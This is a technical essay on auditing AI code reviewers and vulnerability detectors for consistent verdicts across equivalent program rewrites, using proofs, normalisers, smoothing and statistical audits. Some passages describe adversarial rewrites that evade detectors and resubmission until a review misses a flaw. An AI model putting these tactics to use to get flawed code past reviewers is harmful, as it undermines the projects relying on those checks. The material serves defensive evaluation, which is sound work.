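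The team does not give a price per proof, but it ran the whole evaluation within a month on two subscriptions costing $200 each, or about $44 for each of the nine contracts. That figure includes other work, such as repairing proofs. The subscriptions were flat-rate, so the price may not reflect what the computing cost.

Before starting a proof, the agents compared the specification with the bytecode on random tests. In the seven cases for which the team reports this, they ran between 1,325 and 4,025 tests per contract. For two contracts, the tests missed a known compiler bug that can leave old data in place when a contract replaces a long stored value. The bug appears only if an address calculation passes 2²⁵⁶ and wraps around, which random inputs are very unlikely to cause. The agents found the bug by examining the functions one at a time.

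These proofs compare a program with a specification, not with another version of the program. Proving that two versions refine the same specification shows that they are equivalent only if the specification allows a single result for each input. If it allowed any number from 1 to 10, one version could return 3 and the other 7. The specifications in this study are far stricter, but the comparison leaves out the fee for running a contract and the log of events the contract writes for other software, so a rewrite could change either without affecting the proof.

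The team also measured how long it takes to repair a proof when the code changes, which is closer to the situation in code review. After each of four changes to the source code of Safe, a contract that manages digital wallets, an agent repaired the proof in 39 to 101 minutes. The original proof had taken 18 hours. These changes also required small edits to the specification. Raising an optimiser setting required no such edits, and the repair took 28 minutes, after which both builds had a proof against the same specification. But switching to a different compilation method took 11 hours and 14 prompts, even though the source code stayed the same.

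### Proving a property of one program

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, worked on more ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

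The proofs cover 239 entry points through which testers feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. This holds for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

Each proof is about one program, so it doesn't show that two programs are equivalent. A library that decompresses files and one that always returns an empty file could both pass. But a tester may not need equivalence if the question for the reviewer is narrow enough. Suppose the question is whether any input under 64 MB causes a memory error. If the tester proves that none does in either the original or the rewrite, the right answer is "no" for both, even if they differ in other ways. If the original has a flaw, the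 tester can show that the answer is "yes" for both by finding an input under 64 MB that causes a memory error in each. Either way, the tester has established S(t(p)) = S(p), the condition for a security verdict to carry over, by checking one program at a time.

### Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent

A much easier check would be to show a language model both versions and ask whether they are equivalent. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages. In an early version, the best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78 percent of the time. The published version covered 19 models, and the best scores in its hardest categories were 63.8 and 76.2 percent, where guessing would score 50.

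Scores on simpler tests are now much higher. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied up to five changes to short Python exercises. Qwen3-235B judged 99.69 percent of 4,500 pairs correctly when told to reason step by step, but at most 88 percent without that instruction. Non-equivalent pairs differ by changes such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. The labels are based on each exercise's tests, and the team removed comments and formatting differences before making the pairs.

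A model can give a correct verdict without finding the relevant change. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71 percent of the pairs correctly, but when told that a pair was not equivalent, it identified the change responsible only 54.44 percent of the time.

Programs written by different people are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) used solutions to programming-contest problems. It treated two accepted solutions as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected solution as non-equivalent. The table gives results for pairs in Python.

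| Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% |

Mistral-7B called almost every pair equivalent, so it would score about 51 percent on a test with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. Some pairs labelled non-equivalent may compute the same results, because contest websites also reject programs that are too slow. Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini's answers often changed between identical runs. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in the table and would probably do better.

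Even an imperfect judge can remove many invalid pairs. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are invalid, and keeps those that the judge labels equivalent. At o4-mini's rates in the table, 640 valid pairs and 14 invalid ones would remain, so the invalid share would fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

The 160 lost valid pairs are unlikely to be a random selection. The published version of *EquiBench* concludes that models often rely on how similar two programs look. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, by Oza, Govil and colleagues, found this brittleness in models asked to judge equivalence. The model judging equivalence may therefore have the same fault that the tester wants to measure in the reviewer.

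For example, suppose a reviewer's verdict flips on 4 percent of valid pairs whose two versions look alike and 30 percent of those whose versions look different. With 50 pairs of each kind, the flip rate is 17 percent. If the judge keeps 45 of the similar-looking pairs but only 20 of the different-looking ones, the expected flips fall to 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 out of 65, or 12 percent. The judge's filtering makes the reviewer look more consistent than it is, even though every remaining pair is valid.

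A model that writes proofs for Lean may also fail on the pairs that look most different, so leaving out undecided pairs can cause the same bias. But the model can't add an invalid pair to the test by mistake, because Lean would reject the proof.

### What a comparison of compiled code leaves out

A checker that compares compiled code doesn't have to handle comments, layout or local variable names, which makes its proofs easier. But an AI reviewer reads the source code, which includes all of these, and they may influence its verdict.

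Suppose two versions of `sum` are identical except that one has a comment saying that callers must check the length of the list. They compile to identical instructions, so proving them equivalent is trivial. But a reviewer might warn about reading past the end of the list only in the version without the comment. The proof can't show whether that difference is a fault. If every caller does check the length, the comment led the reviewer to the right conclusion, but if one does not, the reviewer should have checked the callers instead of relying on the comment.

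A tester can separate these effects with two sets of pairs, one that changes only the code structure and one that changes only the names or comments. The same equivalence check can certify that the two versions in each pair behave the same, but for the second set, someone still has to decide whether the changed words justified a different verdict from the reviewer.

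## Can a reviewer's verdict be guaranteed not to change?

A Lean proof that a program p and its rewrite t(p) are equivalent does not guarantee verdict invariance, f(t(p)) = f(p). That requires a second proof about the reviewer f, because the first covers only the two programs. For example, a reviewer that rejected every file containing the letter q would change its verdict if someone renamed `count` to `quantity`, even if Lean had verified that the two versions were equivalent.

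For a single pair of programs, nobody needs a proof that the verdict stays the same, because running the reviewer on both versions shows whether it changes, apart from random variation. A proof matters for rewrites that nobody has tried, but it can't cover all of them. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (Kincaid and Zhu, 2026) points out that no program analysis can give equivalent results for all equivalent programs, because of Rice's theorem. According to this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

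The same argument applies to an AI reviewer that always answers yes or no. If it always gave equivalent programs the same answer, its answer would be a property of behaviour, so it would have to be the same for all programs, as with a reviewer that approves everything. A useful reviewer can therefore be invariant only under a limited list of rewrites. Strictly, the theorem applies only if programs can be arbitrarily long. A model with a limited input can read only finitely many programs, and a table of right answers for those exists in principle, but nobody knows how to fill it in.

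### Giving the reviewer the same text

The simplest guarantee comes from a normaliser N, which converts each program to a normal form before the reviewer reads it. If N(t(p)) = N(p), then a deterministic reviewer g satisfies

g(N(t(p))) = g(N(p)),

because both sides are the same calculation on the same input. The proof needs no knowledge of how g works, so g can be a language model of any size.

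Here is a harmless renaming:

```c
unsigned area(unsigned w, unsigned h) { return w * h; }
unsigned area(unsigned width, unsigned height) { return width * height; }
```

A normaliser that numbers the parameters in order turns both into

```c
unsigned area(unsigned v1, unsigned v2) { return v1 * v2; }
```

The normaliser needs the same preconditions as a refactoring tool, since a name such as `v1` may already be in use.

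Language models are often not deterministic, but the operator can store the verdict for each normal form and return it whenever that form recurs. An agent with tools is harder to handle because it could open the original file in the repository and read the names that the normaliser removed. The normaliser therefore has to cover everything the agent can read.

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* works out the theory for any set of rules by treating each program as a point and joining two points with a line if a permitted rule turns one program into the other. A classifier is invariant exactly when it gives a single label to each connected group of points, so the normaliser N can map the whole group to any fixed member. But a group can grow exponentially with the number of rules, which makes it impractical to search, so the researchers built a faster, approximate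 normaliser called FastNorm. It counts 16 features of a program's text, such as the number of `for` loops, and applies only rules that lower the total. For instance, it turns `for` loops into `while` loops, but never the reverse. The total is a whole number that falls with every step, so a program whose total starts at 12 reaches its final form in at most 12 steps.

The team tested FastNorm on a neural network that predicts which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ program. They ran an automated search for rewrites that would make the network's prediction wrong.

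| Version of the network | Accuracy on original programs | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 88.4% | 0.9% |
| Trained on rewritten programs | 76.7% | 25.1% |
| Reading normal forms | 78.7% | 71.5% |

FastNorm covers 35 of the 42 kinds of rewrite used in the search. When the search used only those 35, accuracy was 73.7 percent. A perfect normaliser would have kept accuracy at 78.7 percent, so FastNorm evidently leaves some equivalent programs in different forms. When the search used only the other seven, accuracy was 49.9 percent.

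Normalising also lowered accuracy on the original programs by almost 10 points, because it removes some of the style by which the network recognises an author. The team left out renaming for this reason. A code reviewer depends less on style, but normalising can also remove evidence that it needs. Suppose 100 functions have the same normal form, and the original names show that 30 of them don't do what their authors intended. A reviewer that reads only the normal form must give all 100 the same verdict, so at most 70 of its verdicts can be right.

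A normaliser can remove the flaw the reviewer is looking for. FastNorm changes every integer type to `long long`, which has at least 64 bits. If it rewrote the earlier `with_margin` function this way, adding 100 to 2147483600 would no longer overflow. The reviewer would then give consistent verdicts on a program without the bug. Removing the bug hardly matters for identifying authors, but a normaliser for security review has to preserve the security property S, as the auditor's rewrites must.

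Nor can better engineering produce a normal form for all equivalent programs, because comparing the normal forms would then decide equivalence.

Some detectors discard part of the program, with no guarantee that the result is unique. The detector in *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives its language model only the statements connected with a possible vulnerability, called a slice. This filters out many irrelevant changes. But when the researchers applied four kinds of rewrite to slices from the PrimeVul dataset, a larger share of the detector's warnings were false alarms and it also caught more of the real flaws, so some of its verdicts must have changed.

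### Building the guarantee into the network

A network can also be designed so that certain rewrites can't affect its output. Pei, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for reordering statements in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*. Swapping the statements in `x = 2; y = 4;` doesn't change the program's behaviour, but swapping those in `x = 2; y = x;` can.

The SymC network starts from a symmetry group, a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. Here, the members are safe reorderings of a program's statements.

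SymC represents each part of the program as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Its self-attention layers repeatedly update each embedding with a weighted mixture of the others. Pei and colleagues designed these layers to be equivariant. If r is this part of the network, c the code and g a reordering from the group, then

r(g(c)) = g(r(c)).

In other words, if two statements change places, their embeddings change places too but keep the same values. The final part of the network, h, then combines the embeddings in a way that ignores order, for example by averaging them. With one number per statement, 1, 5, 3 and 5, 1, 3 both average 3. The output is therefore invariant:

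h(r(g(c))) = h(g(r(c))) = h(r(c)).

Self-attention with no information about order is equivariant under every reordering, including reorderings that change what the code does. It would treat `x = 1; x = 2;` and `x = 2; x = 1;` alike, although they leave different values in x. SymC prevents this by adding a table of distances to the attention calculation. The distances come from a graph of the dependencies between statements.

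The team compared SymC with other models on reordered code. The table shows how often each model's answer changed.

| Model | Predicted function name | Defect or no defect |
|---|---|---|
| SymC | 0% | 0% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 18% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 13.5% |
| WizardCoder (3 billion parameters) | 14% | 6.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 31% | 1.3% |

SymC's zeros follow from its design. The defect column is closer to code review, and its rates are much lower, partly because the task has only two possible answers. The other models are now old, and random variation may explain some of GPT-4's changes. GPT-4's F1 score for function names rose only from 30.3 to 30.7, although 43 percent of the names changed.

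### Does the dependence graph keep every symmetry?

Pei and colleagues define their symmetries using an interpretation graph. It has a node for each instruction and an arrow wherever one instruction uses another's output on some possible run. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the nodes that leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. Building this graph would mean following every possible run, so SymC uses a program dependence graph instead, which a tool can compute without running the program. The tool adds an arrow wherever it can't rule out that one statement depends on another.

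Pei and colleagues justify the substitution by stating that the graph with more arrows keeps all the automorphisms of the graph with fewer. This is not true in general, because adding arrows can remove automorphisms as well as create them. Three nodes A, B and C with no arrows have six automorphisms, one for each possible order. Adding an arrow from A to B leaves only the automorphism that moves nothing. Adding another from A to C allows B and C to be swapped again.

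The lost symmetries matter in practice. SymC treats any two statements that access memory as dependent. In C, the order of the statements in `*p = 1; *q = 2;` makes no difference if they write to places in memory that don't overlap. But the graph contains an arrow between the statements, and swapping them reverses the arrow, so SymC's output may change. Pei and colleagues acknowledge shortly afterwards that their cautious analysis may miss symmetries, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

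The mistake narrows the guarantee but does not make it false for code without loops. If every real dependence has an arrow and all arrows point forwards, no automorphism can put a statement before one that it depends on. The formal definition is also stricter than it needs to be. For example, if the only arrow runs from A to B, statement C can safely go anywhere, yet no automorphism moves it. SymC should handle this case too if it recalculates the distances for the reordered program, because each statement then keeps the same distances to the others.

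The guarantee doesn't extend to other rewrites. On a set of rewrites that SymC wasn't designed for, such as renaming, CodeLlama scored about 10 percent higher than SymC at predicting function names. Pei and colleagues suggest that renaming could be treated as a permutation of the vocabulary. Deleting dead code is harder to include because it has no unique inverse and so doesn't belong to a group. The guarantee also depends on how the network is built, so a company can't add it to an existing language model with a prompt.

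### Majority votes over altered copies

Randomised smoothing runs an existing classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the majority verdict. If two inputs are similar, many of their altered copies will be identical, so the votes can't differ much.

For images, the method adds random numbers to the pixels, but this makes no sense for text or program files. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) instead delete parts of the input at random. They tested this on MalConv, a network that reads the bytes of a Windows program and labels it malicious or harmless.

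The certificate comes from a short calculation. Suppose each byte has probability d of being deleted, and a share μ of the votes on the original file go to the winning verdict. An attacker then changes r bytes. With probability dʳ, the random deletions remove all the changed bytes, and the copy could equally well have come from the original file. The edit can therefore affect at most a share 1 − dʳ of the votes, and the winning verdict keeps at least

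μ − (1 − dʳ).

It still wins if this is more than one half. When d is 99.5 percent and the vote is unanimous, the largest possible r is 138, since 0.995¹³⁸ is just over 0.5. Huang and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 137 bytes, almost the maximum for that deletion rate. The radius counts inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, and the median was about 0.06 percent of the file size.

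At that setting, the classifier received only about one byte in 200 but was right 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.9 percent without smoothing. A deletion rate of 99.9 percent raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7 percent.

The certificates also hold only with high probability, not with certainty. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, explains that smoothing estimates its votes by random sampling and uses confidence bounds to allow for the error.

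For source code, the larger problem is that the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Renaming `i` to `index` adds four characters at each use, so 40 uses make 160 edits. That exceeds a radius of 138, although the program does the same thing. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` in the original `sum` function takes only one edit, but it makes the function read past the end of a correctly sized list. A detector whose verdict is certified for even one edit must give both versions the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary language, where replacing "likes" with "hates" changes one word and reverses the meaning.

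Real attacks on malware detectors often exceed the certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) therefore considers RS-Del's certificates meaningful only against small edits. Smoothing can still help outside the radius, but without a guarantee. In RS-Del's own tests, the smoothed detector resisted four of six published attacks better than the unsmoothed one.

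Later work adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the input. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report that for natural-language text this increased the median number of inputs covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase that large can come from allowing only about five more word replacements, because a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 million possible one-word replacements.

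### Counting names instead of characters

Smoothing would suit code better if renaming a variable counted as one edit, however often the variable appears. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between programs this way. Its method, EnBecome, makes 100 copies of a program, randomly changes characters in 90 percent of the identifiers in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the model's verdicts on them. It needs no access to the model's internals.

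On a defect-detection task, EnBecome reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 42.4 to 9.7 percent, with almost no effect on accuracy. Han and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.63 identifiers, in programs that average 6.55 identifiers, but the proof behind this radius has two gaps.

The first gap is the proof's assumption that altering a name hides it completely, so that two programs become identical once the method has altered every name that differs. EnBecome changes only some characters. If one version calls a variable `env` and the other calls it `ctx`, the altered names might be `enQv` and `ctQx`. The model still receives two different inputs, so its votes may differ.

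The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if the events were independent. Suppose 80 percent of the copies vote for the original verdict, and 35 percent still contain a name that the attacker changed. The proof assumes the attacker can remove at most 0.8 × 35 = 28 points from the vote, which leaves 52 percent and a valid certificate. But all the affected copies may have voted for the original verdict. If the attacker changes all those votes, only 45 percent remain and the verdict flips.

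The figure of 1.63 is therefore not a proven guarantee. Even with a sound proof, an average radius would not protect every program, because some programs have a smaller one. Replacing each chosen name with a neutral placeholder and subtracting the full 35 points would close both gaps, but would probably make the radius smaller. Replacing all the names with placeholders in a fixed order would give a normal form, which covers every renaming of those variables without a vote.

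A certificate can also apply to measurements taken from a program instead of its text. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) convert each Windows program into 2,381 numbers that describe its structure. They then hide some groups of numbers, add noise to others, and take a vote over 50 such copies. The certificate covers changes to the numbers up to a certain size, so covering a rewrite rule would also require a proof that the rule never changes them by more than that.

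### Training on rewritten programs

Adversarial training tries to teach the model invariance. At each step, it searches for a permitted rewrite A(x) of a training program x that makes the model do badly, then adjusts the model to give the right answer y on that rewrite. The aim is to find a model f that minimises

the sum over all (x, y) of max L(f, A(x), y),

where L measures the error and the maximum is over permitted rewrites.

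In the defect-detection experiment by Han and colleagues, two defences that train the model with altered examples reduced the average attack success rate from 42.4 percent to 21.8 percent (RoPGen) and 27.3 percent (SPACE). Both also made the model slightly more accurate on ordinary code. Such training is therefore worthwhile, but it offers no guarantee, because the model may still fail on rewrites that the search did not find.

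In the authorship study, the adversarially trained network was right about 60 percent of the time against the limited search used in training, but only 25.1 percent of the time against a more thorough search. Training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* proves that perfect adversarial training and perfect normalisation would achieve the same accuracy under attack if every rewrite could be reversed. The methods differ greatly in practice because it is hard to find the worst rewrite at each step of adversarial training. The paper also suggests combining them, using a normaliser for the rewrites it can handle and adversarial training for the rest.

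### Proving invariance for an existing network

One could also try to prove that an ordinary trained network is invariant, but checking every possible input is infeasible. Huang, Marchant and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 128 bytes for one file by brute force would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the model.

Verification methods instead calculate a range that contains every possible output. They start with a range for the inputs and work out how each layer of the network can change it. These ranges can easily become too wide to be useful. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one layer makes two copies of it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each copy gives a range of −1 to 1. More precise methods also track how the values are related, but they require more computation.

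In 2023, Huang, Marchant and colleagues cited one method that could certify a network under rules for inserting and deleting text. It was practical only for small sets of rules and worked only for LSTMs, an older kind of network that is usually far smaller than a modern language model. Commercial reviewers are harder to certify because they generate text one piece at a time, each depending on the ones before it, and may also run tools or consult other models. A proof about a single calculation inside the network would cover only part of that process.

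Size is one obstacle. Another is that many of the models in the earlier studies changed their verdicts after valid rewrites. Such a model can't be proved invariant for all programs, however good the verification tools become, because it isn't invariant. Verification could still establish invariance for a particular program and its permitted rewrites, or for a network designed to have the property.

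### Conventional analysers are not always steady either

Long before language models, programmers used static analysers, which look for errors by reasoning about a program without running it. Engineers write their rules explicitly, yet harmless changes can affect their results too. Kincaid and Zhu give an example based on these two loops:

```c
i = 1;
while (i < 5) { i++; }
```

```c
x = 1; y = 0;
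while (x < 5) { x++; y += x; }
```

Apart from its name, `x` behaves exactly like `i`. The second program also keeps a total in `y`, which has no effect on `x`. But a standard analysis that describes the possible values with linear inequalities finds 1 ≤ i ≤ 5 for the first program and only x ≤ 5 for the second. Suppose each loop body began by dividing by `i` or `x` respectively. In the first program, `i` lies between 1 and 4 at that point, so the analysis could rule out division by zero. In the second, it would establish only that `x` is less than 5, which allows 0, so it might raise a false alarm.

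The cause is a step called widening, in which the analyser estimates where a loop is heading instead of following every round. The estimate depends on how the analyser represents the values. Kincaid and Zhu describe an alternative that summarises how each variable changes. After k rounds, `i` has grown by k in the first program, and `x` has grown by k in the second. The two summaries agree once `x` is renamed and `y` is left out.

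Under their general definition, an analysis is robust if, whenever two programs are related in a certain way, its results for them are related in the same way. After a renaming, for example, the results should be the same except for the names. They prove that an analysis is robust to a class of changes if each of its basic operations is and every loop in the program has a single point of entry.

For loop unrolling, in which a compiler copies a loop's body several times, the theorem guarantees only that the analyser's result for the unrolled program is at least as precise as for the original, so the verdict may change. If the analyser warns whenever it can't prove that an operation is safe, unrolling may remove a false alarm but can never create a new one.

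## What can an audit based on verified rewrites establish?

Nobody can yet prove that a commercial AI reviewer is invariant, so an auditor has to test it. The auditor gives the reviewer many verified pairs, each consisting of a program and a rewrite with evidence that the two behave alike, and counts how often its verdict differs between the two versions. Accuracy on ordinary code is no substitute for this test. Wu and colleagues compared vulnerability detectors on C and C++ code before and after rewriting, and found little correlation between a model's accuracy on the originals and its robustness to the rewrites.

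### What to settle before testing

The auditor first declares which programs and rewrite rules the audit covers, and which property S the rules preserve, such as whether any input makes the program write outside an array. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on assessing networks by mathematical proof, similarly requires anyone who applies its stability test to define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold. Two networks can be compared accurately only if they perform the same task and undergo the same test on the same set of inputs.

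For a code reviewer, the auditor sorts each written review into categories, such as "reports an out-of-bounds write" and "does not", and treats those categories as the outputs. The auditor must also decide in advance how to count a missing or garbled answer. In their study of vulnerability detectors under edits that still compile, Sun and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers in the detector's favour. This had little effect because more than 99.9 percent of the answers were readable, but it could matter for a reviewer that writes free text.

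Every pair also needs a grade of evidence, because each kind of check leaves something open.

| Evidence that the pair is valid | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Both versions compile to identical code | Another compiler or other options may give different code |
| A proof covers S for every input | S or the language may be defined wrongly |
| Tests find no difference | An untried input may separate the versions |
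| The rewrite compiles | Almost any change of behaviour |

Reporting results by grade helps to distinguish verdict flips caused by faulty rewrites from those caused by an inconsistent reviewer. If verdicts flip on 3 percent of proved pairs and 9 percent of pairs that only passed tests, some of the extra flips may be correct responses to rewrites that changed the program's behaviour. The tested programs may also be harder to review.

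The reviewer has to stay fixed too, including its model version, prompt, tools and access to the rest of the repository. Sun and colleagues identify the commercial models they tested by dated version. For GPT-4o, they set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. They used the default for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI did not offer that setting. An auditor who can't turn off the randomness has to measure it by having the reviewer judge the same code more than once.

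Finally, the audit needs both flawed and sound programs. On one dataset, the detector in *LLMxCPG* caught more flaws after rewriting but also gave a larger share of false warnings. An audit that used only flawed programs would have shown only the improvement.

### Flips, false alarms and surviving detections

The flip rate for a family of rules is the share of its pairs on which the verdict changed. An overall rate depends on the auditor's mix of families. Suppose a reviewer flips on 1 percent of pairs in one family and 15 percent in another. If nine-tenths of the pairs come from the first family, the overall rate is 2.4 percent, but with equal numbers it is 8 percent. Li and colleagues found that rewriting lowered the performance of most vulnerability detectors, and that the size of the drop depended on the type of rewrite.

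The false-alarm rate is the share of sound programs that the reviewer flags, measured before and after rewriting. Sun and colleagues tested 500 sound functions and found that rewriting never caused a new false alarm. However, two of their six detectors flagged 54 and 70 percent of sound code before any rewriting, so they had fewer correct approvals that rewriting could overturn.

Sun and colleagues also introduced a joint measure, which they call Complete Resistance. Let D be the set of flaws that a detector finds in the original programs, and let Dₖ be those it still finds under variant k. With K variants, the measure is

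|D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ D_K| / |D|,

the share of detected flaws that the detector still finds under every variant tested. For five of the six detectors, at most 13 percent of the detected flaws survived all the variants. The team designed these variants to mislead detectors, so the result does not describe ordinary differences in style. The evidence for the pairs also stops at parsing and compilation.

The joint measure contains information that separate flip rates do not. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 flaws in the original code, and each of five variants makes it miss ten of them. If it misses the same ten each time, it catches 70 of the 80 flaws in every variant, or 87.5 percent. If it misses a different ten each time, it catches only 30 in every variant, or 37.5 percent. The flip rate is 12.5 percent for every variant in both cases, but a submitter who needs only one variant to work can get 50 of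 the flaws past the reviewer in the second case, compared with ten in the first.

Adding variants can only lower the joint measure or leave it unchanged, so an audit with ten variants is not comparable with one that used five. Random variation between runs also lowers the measure. A reviewer that reports a particular flaw in 95 percent of runs will report it in all five runs on unchanged code 0.95⁵ = 77 percent of the time. The right baseline for five variants is therefore five repeat reviews of the original rather than one. In the study by Sun and colleagues, chance probably explains little, since changing GPT-4o's temperature moved its result by only 1.8 percentage points.

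A reviewer can score high without being useful. One that flags everything scores 100 percent, as does one that finds only two flaws out of 100 but still finds both after the code is rewritten. The auditor should report the joint measure alongside the share of flaws found in the original code and the false-alarm rate.

### What 600 pairs can show

Suppose an auditor draws 600 verified pairs at random from the declared set, and no verdict flips. If the true flip rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. For p = 0.5 percent, that is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. The auditor can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the flip rate is at most about 0.5 percent. The rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after no events in n independent trials, gives the same result, 3/600. A bound of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 pairs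 without a flip.

The bound is weaker if the pairs are not independent. An auditor might make the 600 pairs by applying six rewrites to each of 100 programs. If the reviewer's steadiness depends mainly on the program, these pairs provide little more evidence than 100 independent pairs, and the bound is close to 3 percent. A perfect result on 100 pairs in each of six families also gives a bound of about 3 percent per family.

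A reviewer with any randomness will probably produce some flips. Suppose it produces 12 in the 600 rewritten pairs (2 percent) and 9 when it judges the 600 original programs a second time (1.5 percent). If rewriting had no effect, each of the 21 flips would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least this uneven would then occur about two times in three, so chance could easily explain the difference.

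Rewriting could still be adding as much as 2 points to the flip rate, because the measured difference of 0.5 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Against a baseline of 9 flips, the auditor would need about 21 to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level. A larger sample would also help. At the same rates, 6,000 pairs would give 120 flips against 90, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 25.

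Flips that come from chance are still errors. If the verdict is a yes or no about S, and a proof shows that S is the same for both programs in each pair, then one verdict in each of the 12 flipped pairs is wrong.

### Rewrites at random and rewrites by choice

The 0.5 percent bound applies to the average over pairs drawn from the declared distribution. Suppose a flawed program has 1,000 permitted rewrites, and the reviewer misses the flaw in three of them. A randomly chosen rewrite then hides the flaw 0.3 percent of the time, which is consistent with the bound. But a submitter who chooses the rewrite needs only one of those three, and the bound does not limit how likely the submitter is to find one.

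A submitter who can request repeated reviews does not need to know in advance which rewrite will work. With a 0.5 percent chance of a miss on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one miss in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A project can reduce this risk by limiting the number of automatic reviews per change. It can also keep a security finding open until someone resolves it, even if the next review omits it.

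ISO/IEC distinguish local robustness guarantees, which cover every permitted variation of one sample input, from global guarantees, which cover all possible inputs. A random sample of pairs provides neither, because it leaves most variations of each program untested. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

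An auditor can also search for rewrites that change the verdict. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. They note that new defences often look powerful and then fail against unforeseen attacks. A successful search gives the auditor a definite result, a valid pair with a wrong verdict, but if the search finds nothing, a different search or a larger budget might still find such a pair.

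### When the reviewer changes

An audit result applies only to the configuration that the auditor tested. A new model, prompt or tool creates a different function f, and the old flip rate is then at best a rough guide to the new one. Such changes are frequent. For example, either of the Copilot features that GitHub previewed in late November 2026 could alter a verdict on unchanged code.

The verified pairs remain valid after such an update, because the evidence that two programs behave alike does not depend on the reviewer. The auditor can reuse them to test the updated reviewer without new proofs. Repeating the audit on 600 pairs takes 1,800 reviews, two of each original and one of each rewrite. The auditor should keep some pairs unpublished or draw new ones by the same procedure, since a later model may have seen published pairs in training. If the reviewer is a hosted service that can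 change without notice, repeating some of the first reviews at the end of the audit may reveal a change.

Translation validation deals with updates more easily because a validator checks every program the compiler produces, including those produced after an update. The audit checks each pair of programs in the same way, and a proof that the two are equivalent can cover every input. There is no comparable proof for the reviewer's verdict, so for a new program the auditor can offer only the reviewer's record on a sample of other programs.

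An operator could come closer to validation by having the reviewer judge several verified versions of each submitted change and calling in a person whenever the verdicts differ. This tests the submitted program itself, but only in the versions tried, and the reviewer may make the same mistake on all of them. Sun and colleagues tested a related defence, a majority vote over five copies with some variables renamed at random. It lowered the success rate of one kind of attack by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points across three models.

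### What standards and the law require

The NIST report is voluntary guidance. It describes attacks and defences but does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, so an auditor cannot take a target flip rate from it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together, because improving one often harms the other. They consider formal verification promising for neural networks but limited by the computing power it needs, the size of today's models and the kinds of calculation it supports. Their discussion of evasion covers malware and phishing detectors, and their general advice applies equally well to models that look for flaws in code.

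The ISO/IEC standard, also voluntary, comes closer to naming code reviewers. It lists "Big Code", meaning automatic learning from existing code, among the fields to which its notion of a domain applies. It recommends a stability test for any decision that a neural network makes, such as a classification. A learned detector that labels functions fits this description well, but a commercial reviewer fits it less well because its verdict may depend on several models, external tools and the contents of a repository.

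*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include a rewrite chosen to mislead a reviewer. The article sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

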